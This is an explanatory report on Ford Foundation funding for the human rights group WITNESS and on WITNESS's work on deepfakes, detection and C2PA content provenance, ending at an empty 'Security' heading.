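# Ford Foundation funding for WITNESS and its "Prepare, Don't Panic" work on deepfakes

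## WITNESS and the Ford grants, 2009 to 2027

WITNESS is an international nonprofit based in Brooklyn, New York, that helps people use video and other technology to document human rights abuses. The musician Peter Gabriel co-founded it because he believed video could serve human rights, according to the Skoll Foundation's *Police Violence, Video, and Truth Telling at WITNESS*. Since its founding in 1992, it has worked with more than 570 human rights groups and trained over 19,000 human rights defenders, according to WITNESS's *Financial Statements* for the year to June 2025. "Human rights defender" is the field's term for anyone who works to expose or resist abuses.

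WITNESS began "Prepare, Don't Panic," its initiative on deepfakes, in 2018, the year of an expert convening on the subject. The initiative helps human rights defenders and journalists prepare for fabricated footage and presses technology companies to protect the people who film.

The Ford Foundation has supported WITNESS since at least 2009. Ford is the second-largest private foundation in the United States, with a $16 billion endowment and a main focus on social justice and equality, according to Devex's *The Ford Foundation's top BUILD grantees*. Ford's direct grants have gone to WITNESS as an organization, and none has deepfakes as its stated purpose.

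### Terms

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Synthetic media is the broader category of all media that AI generates or alters, and much of it is harmless. A shallowfake is real footage made misleading without AI, by editing it, slowing it down or adding a false caption.

Fakes also do damage by casting doubt on genuine recordings. The liar's dividend is the advantage a wrongdoer gains by dismissing real footage as fake. If a bystander films an official committing an abuse, the official can now claim that AI made the video, and the bystander has to show that it is real.

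The two main technical responses to deepfakes are detection and content provenance. Detection means examining a file for signs that AI made or altered it. WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which began in 2023, gives suspected fakes to forensic experts to examine. Content provenance is a record of where a file came from and how it was changed. The best-known open standard for it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

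### The grants in Ford's database

Ford's online grants database has ten entries that list WITNESS, Inc. as the grantee. Their titles changed slowly. The first, from 2009, is *General support for its worldwide human rights video advocacy programs*. The 2010 entry is *General support for video advocacy to open the eyes of the world*, a title Ford used again in 2011, 2012 and October 2013. The April 2013 entry is nearly the same, *General support to use video to open the eyes of the world*.

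Ford's grants began to emphasize training in 2015 with *General support to train and support activists and citizens around the world*. In 2018, Ford kept that aim with *General support for training and technical assistance to activists and citizens* and added money to strengthen WITNESS itself. The 2023 grant, *Core support for training and technical assistance to civil society organizations*, focused on Latin America. The most recent grant is *General support for strengthening the global use and governance of media technologies*, which Ford approved in May 2025 and backdated to February.

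The table shortens the longer purposes. The last column divides each grant evenly over its term.

| Purpose, in Ford's words | Amount | Approved | Term | Type | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General support for its worldwide human rights video advocacy programs | $100,000 | Mar 2009 | Mar 2009 – Feb 2010 | Regular | $100,000 |
| General support for video advocacy to open the eyes of the world … | $200,000 | Apr 2010 | Mar 2010 – Feb 2011 | Regular | $200,000 |
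| General support for video advocacy to open the eyes of the world … | $500,000 | May 2011 | Mar 2011 – Feb 2012 | Regular | $500,000 |
| General support for video advocacy to open the eyes of the world … | $350,000 | May 2012 | Mar 2012 – Feb 2013 | Regular | $350,000 |
| General support to use video to open the eyes of the world … | $150,000 | Apr 2013 | Apr 2013 – Mar 2014 | Regular | $150,000 |
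| General support for video advocacy to open the eyes of the world … | $700,000 | Oct 2013 | Sept 2013 – Aug 2015 | Regular | $350,000 |
| General support to train and support activists and citizens around the world … | $300,000 | Oct 2015 | Sept 2015 – Aug 2016 | Regular | $300,000 |
| General support for training and technical assistance to activists and citizens … | $2,810,000 | Nov 2018 | Nov 2018 – Oct 2022 | BUILD | $702,500 |
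| Core support for training and technical assistance … focusing on Latin America … | $1,000,000 | Apr 2023 | Apr 2023 – Mar 2026 | Regular | $333,333 |
| General support for strengthening the global use and governance of media technologies … | $400,000 | May 2025 | Feb 2025 – Jan 2027 | Regular | $200,000 |

The ten grants total $6,510,000, including $4,210,000 from November 2018 onward. The 2018 grant was originally $2,760,000, and Ford added $50,000 in October 2020.

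Both totals are minimums. None of the ten grants covers the period from September 2016 to October 2018, but Ford may have funded WITNESS then. *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD* (Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues, 2025) lists WITNESS among the organizations whose BUILD funding began in 2017, a year before the grant in the table. There may have been an earlier award, or the date may only reflect how the foundation sorted its grantees into yearly groups.

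None of the ten entries contains the words "deepfake", "synthetic media", "Prepare, Don't Panic" or "C2PA". The 2025 grant comes closest, since "governance of media technologies" is a fair description of lobbying for better provenance standards, and Ford filed the grant under "Technology" and "Government policy and practice". But it came seven years into the initiative. Ford filed the BUILD grant, which ran through the initiative's first four years, under civic participation, human rights and land management. These labels are weak evidence, since the 2009 grant also carries the "Technology" tag and was made long before anyone spoke of deepfakes.

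### General support and BUILD

General support, also called core support, is money that the recipient may spend on any of its charitable work. With an earmarked or project grant, the recipient has to spend the money on a purpose agreed with the funder in advance. Ford's purpose lines describe what WITNESS does and, in 2023, what Ford wanted emphasized, but they do not set a budget for any one activity.

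In June 2025, WITNESS held $4.5 million in donor-restricted funds. About $2.1 million was for specified programs, and the other $2.4 million was restricted only by time, meaning that WITNESS had to wait for a given year before using it. A multi-year general grant normally falls into the time-restricted category, and once the year arrives, the money joins the common pool that pays salaries, rent and travel. After that, no ledger records whether Ford's money paid for a deepfake workshop or a standards meeting. General grants can also support policy work. According to Ford's notice in the BUILD evaluation, grantees may use them for lobbying and other advocacy within the law, although Ford does not earmark them for it.

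BUILD, short for Building Institutions and Networks, was Ford's program of long, flexible grants. The foundation launched it in 2016 on the premise that five years of general support, plus money to strengthen the organization itself, would make social justice groups more durable and effective. Grantees chose what to strengthen, such as their finances, governance, staffing or digital security. The database lists a four-year BUILD grant to WITNESS. WITNESS's later Ford grants are of the "Regular" type, so it did not move on to BUILD's second round, which began in 2022. The next grant started five months after the BUILD grant ended.

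Ford commissioned the evaluation from the consultancy NIRAS. Dwyer-Voss and colleagues surveyed all 289 organizations that had received first-round BUILD grants between 2016 and 2019 and got 110 usable responses (38 percent). They also interviewed leaders at 27 organizations and ran four focus groups. The list of participants includes WITNESS but not its answers.

In 2024, 83 percent of respondents said BUILD had contributed "to a large extent" to their ability to achieve their mission, up from 70 percent in 2021. Another 13 percent chose "to a small extent". Eighty-five percent considered their organization more financially resilient than before BUILD, and 76 percent said the program had helped them win new funding.

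The share of respondents who reported no negative side effects on their finances fell from half in 2021 to 15 percent in 2024. In 2024, over a third said that uncertainty about future BUILD money disrupted their planning, and 30 percent had grown in ways they could not sustain after the grant, up from 16 percent in 2021. Groups that moved from BUILD to ordinary Ford funding, as WITNESS did, found it harder to set money aside for their own institutional needs.

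These are grantees' own judgments of a program that funded them, in a study that Ford commissioned. Participation was voluntary, US groups were underrepresented in the survey, and there was no control group, which the evaluators considered impossible given the nature of the grants. They also said they could not separate BUILD's effect from that of other flexible multi-year grants. WITNESS, for example, had large general grants from the MacArthur Foundation over the same years. The evaluation is decent evidence that flexible money helps organizations of this kind. It did not assess individual grantees, so it offers no evidence about what BUILD did for WITNESS's work on deepfakes.

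BUILD has since ended. A Ford spokesperson told the news outlet Devex that over 80 percent of the foundation's grants are now flexible and multi-year (*The Ford Foundation's BUILD initiative is over, but its influence isn't*).

### Ford's share of WITNESS's spending

To show how much this money mattered to WITNESS, the table below spreads each grant evenly over the months it covers and compares the result with WITNESS's total spending in each fiscal year, which ends in June. Spending for 2020 to 2023 comes from the tax returns that the news organization ProPublica compiles in *Witness Inc*, and spending for 2024 and 2025 comes from the audited statements.

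| Fiscal year | Ford grants, spread evenly | WITNESS's spending | Ford's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $702,500 | $4,060,770 | 17.3% |
| 2021 | $702,500 | $4,060,247 | 17.3% |
| 2022 | $702,500 | $4,654,213 | 15.1% |
| 2023 | $317,500 | $6,418,816 | 4.9% |
| 2024 | $333,333 | $7,757,629 | 4.3% |
| 2025 | $416,667 | $7,739,962 | 5.4% |

Ford thus covered about a sixth of the budget in the initiative's early years and about a twentieth later. The share fell because the grants shrank by half or more while WITNESS nearly doubled its spending with money from other sources. Since April 2026 only the $400,000 grant has been active. At $200,000 a year, it would cover 2.6 percent of a budget the size of 2025's.

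The shares do not directly measure Ford's funding of the deepfake work. If general support is assumed to spread evenly over everything WITNESS does, Ford paid for about 17 percent of that work in 2020. That assumption is an accounting convention, and the true figure could be higher or lower. The audited statements divide program costs only into "Program" and "Technology" and list no separate cost for the initiative. They describe the Rapid Response Force and the advocacy around C2PA as parts of a larger area of work called Technology Threats and Opportunities.

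By 2025 WITNESS was also in a tighter financial position, which made flexible funding particularly useful. Contributions fell from $7.3 million to $3.9 million in a year, though these figures overstate the drop because WITNESS records a multi-year pledge as income when the donor makes it. WITNESS cut staff in a restructuring that cost $320,026, and its net assets fell by almost $3 million, to $11.5 million. Two donors supplied 53 percent of that year's contributions.

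It is unclear when Ford made the BUILD payments. The commercial site Grantable, which gathers grants from funders' tax filings, lists only $716,667 from Ford for 2020 to 2024 in its profile *Witness Inc*. That sum equals two installments of the 2023 grant ($333,334 and $333,333) plus the $50,000 increase of October 2020. It omits the original $2,760,000, so it greatly understates Ford's contribution for the period. Ford may have paid that amount before 2020. WITNESS's tax returns show contributions rising from $3.9 million in fiscal 2018 to $7.2 million in fiscal 2019, which is consistent with an earlier payment, but WITNESS would have recorded the full pledge in 2019 whenever the cash arrived.

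### Funders with a stated link to the work

Other funders did name synthetic media in their grants. The MacArthur Foundation, a large Chicago grantmaker, gave $10,000 in 2018 for an expert meeting on AI-fabricated video and audio, and $25,000 in 2019 for the launch of, and outreach for, a report on synthetic media and deepfakes. The MacArthur Foundation's *WITNESS* page lists both, along with far larger grants for general operations of $1,050,000 in 2018, $900,000 in 2021 and $750,000 in 2024. MacArthur therefore earmarked $35,000 for work on deepfakes and gave $2.7 million that WITNESS could spend as it saw fit. The small grants show that MacArthur knew about this work and wanted to support it, but they could hardly have sustained it for long.

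The Filecoin Foundation for the Decentralized Web, which promotes storing data across many independent computers, announced an award in April 2023 in *FFDW and WITNESS Collaborate to Preserve Authentic Human Rights Records*. The announcement mentions both shallowfakes and deepfakes as threats to trust in human rights records. Part of the award was for influencing "authenticity infrastructure", the technologies that track where media came from and how people have altered it, so that at-risk communities and not just technology companies would set the terms. The rest was for community archives and for sharing tools and practices among those communities. The foundation gave no amount, but Grantable lists $3 million from it between 2021 and 2023, which would make it WITNESS's largest funder in that data. Grantable gives the purpose of the $1 million for 2023 as "operating". If Grantable is right,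 even this money was less restricted to provenance work than the announcement suggests.

Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, committed C$1,500,197 to WITNESS between December 2020 and March 2024 for *Promoting Civic Voices and Democracy in a time of Misinformation*. The project aimed to build knowledge among technology companies and policymakers so that new technology would help reduce misinformation, and to help vulnerable communities use video safely. The project description fits much of "Prepare, Don't Panic", but deepfakes do not appear in it, and it also covers work with judges and public defenders and work on the rights of women and girls. The grant averaged roughly C$457,000 a year, which was large for a WITNESS project grant. Denmark's foreign ministry has given more, about $1.87 million in installments up to March 2025, for WITNESS's part in its Digital Democracy Initiative,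 but the audited statements do not connect that money to deepfakes.

Ford also has a few indirect links to WITNESS and its field. In 2017, before the deepfake initiative began, Ford, the Skoll Foundation and the documentary organization BRITDOC were the three backers of a Flex Fund grant for a WITNESS project called Mobil-Eyes Us, according to WITNESS's *MEU Project Awarded Flex Fund 2017 Grant*. JustFilms, Ford's documentary film program, has funded Immerse, a magazine about new forms of nonfiction storytelling, but that money was for the magazine. Ford also takes part in Humanity AI, several foundations' pooled fund for AI grants. The fund's May 2026 announcement includes Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together on AI practice, but not WITNESS.

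## The first years of "Prepare, Don't Panic", 2018 to 2022

In early 2018, WITNESS staff began hearing predictions that deepfakes would bring an "infocalypse", a collapse of all trust in images and words. Deepfakes were still rare, and the best-known ones put women's faces into pornography. WITNESS thought the predictions themselves could do harm. Human rights defenders depend on video as evidence, and the more fakes the public expects, the easier it is to dismiss real video as fake, an effect known as the liar's dividend. In *Deepfakery*, Cizek quotes Sam Gregory, then WITNESS's program director, arguing that talk of the "end of truth" helped "people who already are saying you can't believe anything".

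WITNESS also believed that the people deepfakes could harm most were missing from the discussion. Most of the debate was in the United States and Europe and concerned fakes of national politicians, according to WITNESS's *Deepfakes* (2019). Technology companies had a poor record of listening to people elsewhere. In 2018, a coalition from the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) was pressing Facebook to act on real-world harms in Myanmar and Sri Lanka.

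### The June 2018 convening

On June 11, 2018, WITNESS and First Draft, a misinformation project based at the Harvard Kennedy School, brought together thirty technologists, academics, human rights researchers and journalists. MacArthur supported the meeting, which took place five months before Ford's BUILD grant began.

WITNESS's *Mal-uses of AI-generated Synthetic Media and Deepfakes* (2018) describes a disagreement among the participants about how worried to be. Some technical researchers expected detection to keep up with the fakes and thought people were exaggerating what the technology could do. Those who worked at platforms or with vulnerable communities were more concerned, because false content was already causing riots and a single fake of a politician could have huge effects. Others feared that governments would use deepfakes as an excuse to restrict speech and internet access.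 The summary ranked the inability to prove that real footage is real as a greater worry than fakery itself.

After the meeting, WITNESS described five kinds of harm that it thought possible:

- edits that add or remove details in real footage
- convincing doubles of real people, used to incite violence or abuses
- false news reports that copy the signs of a credible source
- perpetrators who dismiss incriminating footage as a deepfake
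- floods of false content that overwhelm fact-checkers

The participants recommended eight next steps. WITNESS agreed to lead research on how to track a file's origin and edits without endangering the people who film, and later published "Ticks or It Didn't Happen" on this subject. The group also wanted platforms to coordinate their responses and to build a reverse video search, because fact-checkers could often expose a recycled photograph in 30 seconds by searching for earlier copies but had no good equivalent for video. Other steps were to model the threats to particular groups, bring forensic researchers and journalists together to test each other's methods, write plans for events such as elections, and do more research. The last was to invite people the meeting had left out, especially from the Global South and from marginalized communities in the United States and Europe.

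The participants' priorities made the need for that step clear. Most came from Silicon Valley and elsewhere in the United States, and in a quick ranking of possible solutions they gave low priority to communication between the AI industry and affected communities.

### The twelve recommendations

WITNESS later set out twelve recommendations on the initiative's web page, *Prepare, Don't Panic*. They fall roughly into five groups.

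WITNESS asked people to tone down their rhetoric and treat deepfakes as an evolution of existing problems, since "our words create many of the harms we fear". It was also wary of simple tips for spotting fakes. Researchers had found that early deepfakes did not blink, and the press reported this widely. Gregory told a workshop in Brazil that one of the researchers received a deepfake that blinked two weeks after publishing the finding. The tip kept circulating and could now lead people to trust a fake. WITNESS preferred to teach people to check a video's source and look for corroboration.

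**Existing harms to women.** The second recommendation was to name and address gender-based violence and cyberbullying, because these harms were already happening. In 2019 the monitoring company Deeptrace estimated that about 96 percent of deepfake videos online targeted women, according to Johnson in *Report on a One-Day Expert Workshop on Understanding Deepfakes*. Someone had pasted the face of the Indian investigative journalist Rana Ayyub into a pornographic video to silence her.

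A threat model sets out who might attack whom, how and why. WITNESS wanted people from around the world to help write these models, within a shared human rights framework, because a remedy designed for American elections might be useless or harmful elsewhere. It also recommended building on the skills of fact-checkers and investigators, connecting frontline groups with experts, and finding ways for civil society, media and platforms to coordinate.

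**Access to detection.** WITNESS wanted fair access to detection tools worldwide and as much investment in detection as in making synthetic media. It also called for research on how to explain manipulation that viewers cannot see. But if everyone can use a detector, forgers can study it and learn to evade it, a trade-off that Partnership on AI calls the Deepfake Detection Dilemma. In early 2021 the two organizations asked focus groups about this problem, each with 12 to 15 people drawn from earlier workshops in Brazil and Africa. WITNESS (2021) reported that many participants accepted controlled access through a trusted intermediary but also wanted open tools for groups that no intermediary would serve. They warned that a country's dominant media companies might have ties to its government.

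The remaining recommendations concerned what to demand of platforms and toolmakers, who would gain or lose from systems for authenticating media, and ethical standards for synthetic media in political and civil society campaigns. WITNESS did not simply want platforms to delete more. YouTube had already removed footage from Syria that could have served as evidence of war crimes, and on a large platform even a tiny false alarm rate would flag many genuine videos.

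### The regional workshops

WITNESS took these questions to three regions and then back to the United States, all during the term of the BUILD grant.

The first was in São Paulo on July 25, 2019, with more than 25 journalists, fact-checkers, technologists and activists. They voted on a list of threats from earlier meetings. Their main concerns were attacks on the reputations of journalists and activists, sexual fakes, attacks on social movements, and the loss of video's value as evidence. Lana Souza, a journalist from one of Rio de Janeiro's largest favelas, said that activists there wanted to get home alive, and that a fake video could set drug dealers or the police against them. Fact-checkers also could not search WhatsApp for old videos with false captions, which was a more basic problem than deepfakes. WITNESS concluded that deepfake detection was "a luxury" until they could.

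On November 26, 2019, WITNESS and the University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights hosted 30 people in Pretoria, most of them from six African countries. The top threats were attacks on the credibility of public figures, journalists and human rights defenders; gender-based attacks on journalists and human rights defenders; and a few good fakes planted in a genuine leak to discredit the whole leak. Johnson drew two contrasts with the American debate. Americans tended to imagine a foreign power making a fake of a senior official, while grassroots groups in Pretoria feared that their own governments might use a fake to justify police action or frame an activist. The groups in Pretoria also worried more about mob violence and state violence than about false beliefs themselves.

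The Pretoria group also reviewed Twitter's draft policy on manipulated media. Most participants preferred labels to removal except in severe cases, partly because fact-checkers cannot easily debunk a video that has been taken down. They doubted that a company with so few staff in Africa could judge local languages and politics.

Thirty-five people attended the Southeast Asia workshop in Petaling Jaya, near Kuala Lumpur, on March 3, 2020. They came from six countries in the region and from India, Sri Lanka and Taiwan. Their biggest fear was a "zero trust" society in which elections and journalism could no longer function, according to WITNESS's *Deepfakes* (2020). Among more specific threats, they worried most about gender-based attacks on activists and journalists. They saw the state as a source of disinformation and did not trust it to regulate deepfakes, since governments could write the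 laws to suit themselves. In Europe and the United States, by contrast, legislation was one of the main remedies under discussion. The participants also asked for a database of experts whom journalists could consult about suspected fakes.

WITNESS held the US workshop after the November 2020 election with the racial justice group MediaJustice, for nearly 30 civil society groups, researchers, journalists and organizers. Participants discussed how visual disinformation affects institutions, and MediaJustice stressed that Black and brown communities had long been targets of other forms of disinformation. The workshop's concerns were therefore closer to those in Pretoria than to Washington's focus on foreign interference.

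Together the workshops reached only about 120 people, all of them invited. Participants heard WITNESS's presentations before ranking threats, and in São Paulo and Pretoria they ranked them from a prepared list. The results are therefore weak evidence of what most Brazilians or South Africans feared, but better evidence that people working outside the United States found some threats obvious that were absent from the American debate, such as police framing an activist.

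### The Myanmar confession

A video from Myanmar soon tested these concerns. As the military seized power in February 2021, a woman filmed her exercise class while a convoy approached a checkpoint behind her. Gregory (2021) wrote in *Authoritarian Regimes Could Exploit Cries of 'Deepfake'*, a WIRED article, that the video was real but amateur investigators spent days debating whether she had used a green screen.

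Gregory wrote about a more serious case in a second WIRED article. In March, military-run television showed Phyo Min Thein, the detained chief minister of Yangon, saying he had given the deposed leader Aung San Suu Kyi silk, dollars and gold bars. His voice sounded wrong and his lips seemed out of sync. Many viewers called the video a deepfake, according to Coconuts' *Is this guy for real?*, and some ran it through free online detectors. One detector rated it fake with more than 90 percent certainty.

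That result was probably wrong. Detectors learn from examples of particular kinds of fakes and can fail on other material. They are also less reliable on compressed video, because compression discards fine detail, including traces that a detector needs. Gregory thought that compression had caused the visible flaws. The minister's stiffness could have come from stress and reading from cards. Gregory concluded that the video was more likely a forced confession than a deepfake, and that someone had probably told the minister what to say.

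The people who ran the test did not know when such tools fail, and they had no expert to ask. Meanwhile, the military government used the minister's statement to support new corruption charges against Aung San Suu Kyi.

The people alleging a deepfake were mostly the military's opponents, so this was not a standard example of the liar's dividend. Gregory feared that the military would learn to use the same doubts against citizens' videos of its abuses. WITNESS concluded that open tools without training or support are "more dangerous than useful" and called for a standing group of forensic experts to take on hard cases. Two years later it started the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force.

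### Deepfakery and "Just Joking!"

WITNESS also studied uses of deepfakes that it wanted to protect. From August to October 2020, it ran Deepfakery, a series of online talks, with the Co-Creation Studio at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The six episodes had 20 panelists, according to Immerse's *A summary of key insights from Deepfakery*. One episode was about *Welcome to Chechnya*, a documentary that gave its vulnerable subjects AI-generated faces to hide their identities. Other episodes covered political satire, historical archives and deepfakes used against journalists.

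The collaboration led to "Just Joking!", a December 2021 report in which Henry Ajder and Joshua Glick analyzed more than 70 cases. Some were effective satire or activism, such as videos that mocked authoritarian leaders or "resurrected" victims of injustice to demand action. In others, people used comedy to glorify the powerful or attack marginalized groups. According to WITNESS's *Deepfakes and Satire Report Released*, the claim of satire often came only after a video had spread and caused harm. Platforms therefore cannot rely on a creator's stated intention, but banning all deepfakes would also remove legitimate satire. Gregory called on platforms and app makers to set consistent rules. Ajder and Glick (2021) explained in *Deepfake Tools of the Trade* that easy-to-use apps had made the problem more pressing. That extract appeared in Immerse, which JustFilms has funded.

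### Did the slogan understate the danger?

Some people at WITNESS's workshops wanted more urgency than the phrase "don't panic" can suggest. In São Paulo, the designer Marlus Araújo argued for making deepfakes famous before an "avalanche" of them arrived. A participant in Pretoria compared deepfakes to counterfeit money, which people ignore until they cannot spend it.

WITNESS argued that deepfakes were not yet widespread, so there was still time to prepare. This was reasonable for elections and news in 2019, but not for sexual deepfakes, which were already hurting women. WITNESS acknowledged this harm in its recommendations and workshops, so the problem was more with the slogan than with the work.

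Sexual deepfakes have since become a much larger problem. In South Korea, recorded deepfake sex crimes rose from 156 in 2021 to 1,202 in 2024 and affected more than 500 schools, according to Digital Watch's *WS #70 Combating Sexual Deepfakes Safeguarding Teens Globally*. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting. The workshops correctly identified the threat but focused on journalists, activists and public figures, and many of the victims have been teenagers.

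The record on elections is more mixed. The São Paulo participants had said that audio received too little attention even though it could be effective and hard to detect. In 2023 and 2024, fake audio appeared in campaigns in Slovakia, Pakistan and the United States, where an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told people not to vote in a primary. GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes* says the Slovak fake helped swing the election, but gives no evidence that it changed enough votes. In April 2025, a month before the Philippine election, WITNESS (2025) trained journalists and activists there and described AI-generated content as a powerful tool for manipulating public opinion. This warning was stronger than its early ones, but it also cited no measured effect on votes.

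WITNESS was right that simpler manipulation would remain important. WITNESS (2024) reported that several participants at a consultation in Brazil that year said shallowfakes were still the most common form of disinformation. Its concern about false claims that content was fake also proved justified, in Georgia as well as Myanmar.

The early hopes for detection proved less realistic. In 2018, participants hoped that within five years platforms would have robust systems for finding deepfakes and the public would know what questions to ask. Five years later, journalists still needed WITNESS to connect them with forensic experts.

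## Content provenance and C2PA, 2019 to 2026

Content provenance relies on cameras and editing programs to record a file's history as people make and change the file. C2PA, a coalition of mostly technology and media companies, formed in 2021 and publishes the leading standard for these records. The coalition draws on two earlier projects, Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and the BBC and Microsoft's Project Origin, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

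### How the standard works

C2PA calls its record a manifest, and the public name for it is Content Credentials. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a technical review published in September 2025, describes how software makes and checks one:

1. The camera or program lists statements about the file, called assertions. They can cover the time and place of recording, the device, any edits and any use of AI.
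2. It computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The hash binds the manifest to that particular file.
3. It gathers the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a secret cryptographic key. A certificate, issued by an outside authority, shows whose key it is.
4. A validator, the software that checks the record, recomputes the hash to see whether the file has changed. It then checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities.

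When someone edits the file in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds a new manifest linked to the old one.

C2PA warns that misinformation can carry valid credentials. It also warns that people may have good reasons not to use credentials, and that viewers should not dismiss footage because it lacks them.

### A bystander's video

Suppose a bystander films a police officer beating a protester, using a phone that signs its footage. The police later say AI made the video. A validator can show that the file has not changed since the phone signed it and that the signing key belongs to a recognized type of device. This evidence helps counter the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain by dismissing real footage as fake. But it does not show what happened before the recording began, and someone could still use a signing phone to film a fake playing on a screen.

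The manifest may also reveal the time, the exact location and the model of the phone. It does not have to include the bystander's name, but the location alone could identify someone who filmed from a bedroom window. An expert who tested C2PA on an election observation mission told the World Privacy Forum that metadata can identify a specific smartphone and its owner.

The bystander can redact the location before sharing the video, though the manifest will show that someone removed location data. The list of editing actions cannot be redacted. To protect other witnesses, the bystander can blur their faces in an editor that supports C2PA, and the new manifest will record the change.

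Much of this provenance information is lost when the bystander posts the video. Most upload processes strip the manifest, as do screenshots and re-encoding. Platforms also compress video, which changes the data, so the original hash would not match even if the manifest survived. The original file on the phone still has its manifest, and the bystander can give that file to a newsroom or a court.

An invisible watermark or a fingerprint (a code computed from how the content looks or sounds) can link a stripped copy back to a manifest in an online store. But the store may hold an older manifest that still includes the location the bystander removed. In *Harms Modelling in the C2PA*, a WITNESS presentation to internet engineers, Castellanos Rivadeneira identified this kind of lookup as a potential source of harm.

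### From "Ticks or It Didn't Happen" to C2PA

In 2013, long before C2PA existed, WITNESS and the Guardian Project released InformaCam, an app that helped activists verify their own footage and later became ProofMode. By 2019 companies wanted to build similar tools into phones and social media. The experts at WITNESS's 2018 convening had asked for research on the risks, so WITNESS published *Ticks or it didn't happen* in 2019. "Tick" is the British word for a checkmark.

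The researchers interviewed 21 tool developers, academics and other practitioners and described 14 dilemmas. The first was who would be left out. The company Amber was building authentication into the body cameras of American police officers, which would give their footage extra proof that protesters' footage lacked. Other dilemmas concerned surveillance, courts that might come to expect forensic proof, and people with old phones or poor connections. A simple tick could also mislead viewers into trusting genuine footage with a false caption.

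WITNESS concluded that provenance should be one signal of trust among others, and that people should be able to opt out without this counting against them. It wanted to settle these questions early, because design choices would be hard to reverse once manufacturers had built them into phones. The study was done before provenance tools were widely adopted, so it could identify risks but not measure how often they occur.

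WITNESS contributed to the Content Authenticity Initiative's 2020 white paper and joined C2PA at its start in 2021. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory (2025) report in *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* that WITNESS helped write the coalition's guiding principles and pressed for a Threats and Harms Task Force. WITNESS has co-chaired the task force and led its work on harms. Tech Policy Press lists Jacobo Castellanos of WITNESS as a co-chair in *Jacobo Castellanos*.

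### The harms model

The task force adapted methods from Microsoft and the consultancy BSR to write a harms model, an assessment of how the standard could hurt people, including those who never use it. Its members set out the standard's purposes and the people it would affect, then listed possible harms, then proposed ways to prevent or reduce them.

They judged each harm by its severity, scale, likelihood and frequency, and by whether it would fall hardest on vulnerable groups. One example was an activist who becomes a target after mistakenly leaving a location in a file. Because the model separates severity from likelihood, a rare but deadly harm can still rank as serious.

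Castellanos Rivadeneira's presentation listed 36 harms, and by 2025 the count was 38. They ranged from lost income to surveillance and physical danger. WITNESS also held consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok.

The ratings are expert judgments rather than measurements. In its model for version 1.4 of the standard, C2PA described separate stages of initial and wide adoption but published results only for initial adoption. WITNESS is most worried about wide adoption, when platforms, courts or governments may expect everyone to have credentials. C2PA dropped the separate stages in its model for version 2.0.

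### What changed in the standard

Under C2PA's guiding principles, the standard must not require people to disclose their identity and must let them remove sensitive information. Version 1.0, published in December 2021, allowed redaction and anonymous or pseudonymous signing, according to WITNESS (2022). In January 2024, version 2.0 removed assertions about identified people from the core standard. A separate group, the Creator Assertions Working Group, took over work on those assertions a month later.

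Version 2.0 also made the standard harder for small organizations to use. Previously, a community newsroom could sign footage in its own name, with a certificate it bought or made itself. WITNESS had already warned that purchased certificates were expensive and that viewers might not trust homemade ones. Under version 2.0, only hardware and software can sign, and signers must be included in C2PA's trust system. C2PA acknowledged that this may raise barriers for small organizations and individuals.

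These changes are documented, but WITNESS's influence on them is harder to establish, since most of the evidence is its own account. C2PA credits WITNESS's research as a basis for the harm ratings, though WITNESS led the writing of that document. The World Privacy Forum attributes the removal of identity partly to concern for at-risk creators, which WITNESS had argued for. The drafters also wanted to separate how a file was made from who made it, and they might have done so without WITNESS. In 2025, Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory wrote that it was too early to tell whether C2PA would act on the harms they had identified when commercial pressures discouraged it.

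### Identity and surveillance

The wider system still includes identity, even though it was moved out of the core standard. The World Privacy Forum explains that the Creator Assertions Working Group's method lets an intermediary verify a person's driver's license or social media accounts and attach that identity to a file. Every participating system that handles the file can read all unredacted parts of the manifest.

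C2PA responds that identity is optional and that software should ask for consent. Some photographers and news organizations want their names attached, to get credit or to show that a picture is theirs. These points are a reasonable defense of the standard itself, but C2PA cannot make every company follow its privacy guidance or stop a government from requiring journalists to identify themselves.

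Even an unnamed signer can be traceable. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, explains that C2PA's certificates act as identifiers, because anyone can link two files signed with the same one. Paquin compares four remedies:

- **Self-made certificates** let people use a pseudonym, but viewers can still link their files, and no outside authority vouches for the signer.
- **One-use certificates** give each file a new certificate. Google uses them on its Pixel 10 phones. Viewers cannot link the files, but the issuer can still recognize every certificate.
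- **Unlinkable signatures** let a photographer prove membership of a news agency, for example, without revealing which member took the picture. The current standard does not support them.
- **Zero-knowledge proofs** let someone show that a signature is valid while hiding the certificate. A phone could sign in the usual way and the owner could anonymize the file afterwards, but current validators cannot read the result.

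One-use certificates would stop the police from linking two of the bystander's videos by their certificates alone, but would not help if the police could force the issuer to hand over its records. Paquin has built prototypes of the last two methods, which would prevent linking even then, but neither works with today's validators.

WITNESS launched the report *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* in Geneva on July 8, 2026. The report, which about thirty experts reviewed, works through seven adversarial scenarios, or imagined cases of someone abusing the system. The scenarios examine how credentials could be used to expose people's identities, profile their behavior and help governments watch them, according to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*. A separate research paper sets out the technical analysis.

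Marks & Clerk, a law firm represented at the launch, describes three of the stories. In one, someone uses credentials to trace a documentary maker. In another, someone uses them to trace a social media creator who criticizes a government. In the third, a person is denied a role because they verified online content that a government considers contrary to its ideology.

WITNESS groups the routes to harm into regulatory misuse, architectural capture and implementation failures. A law that forces journalists to sign with their real names would be regulatory misuse, and an app that adds a location without asking would be an implementation failure. Architectural capture presumably means gaining control of shared parts of the system, such as the trust lists.

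The report urges C2PA and others to set red lines and build new governance mechanisms before harm occurs. Castellanos said at the launch that governance might be the most powerful lever available but got the least attention. The scenarios can help find weak points in the design, but they are not evidence that governments already use Content Credentials in these ways.

### Security

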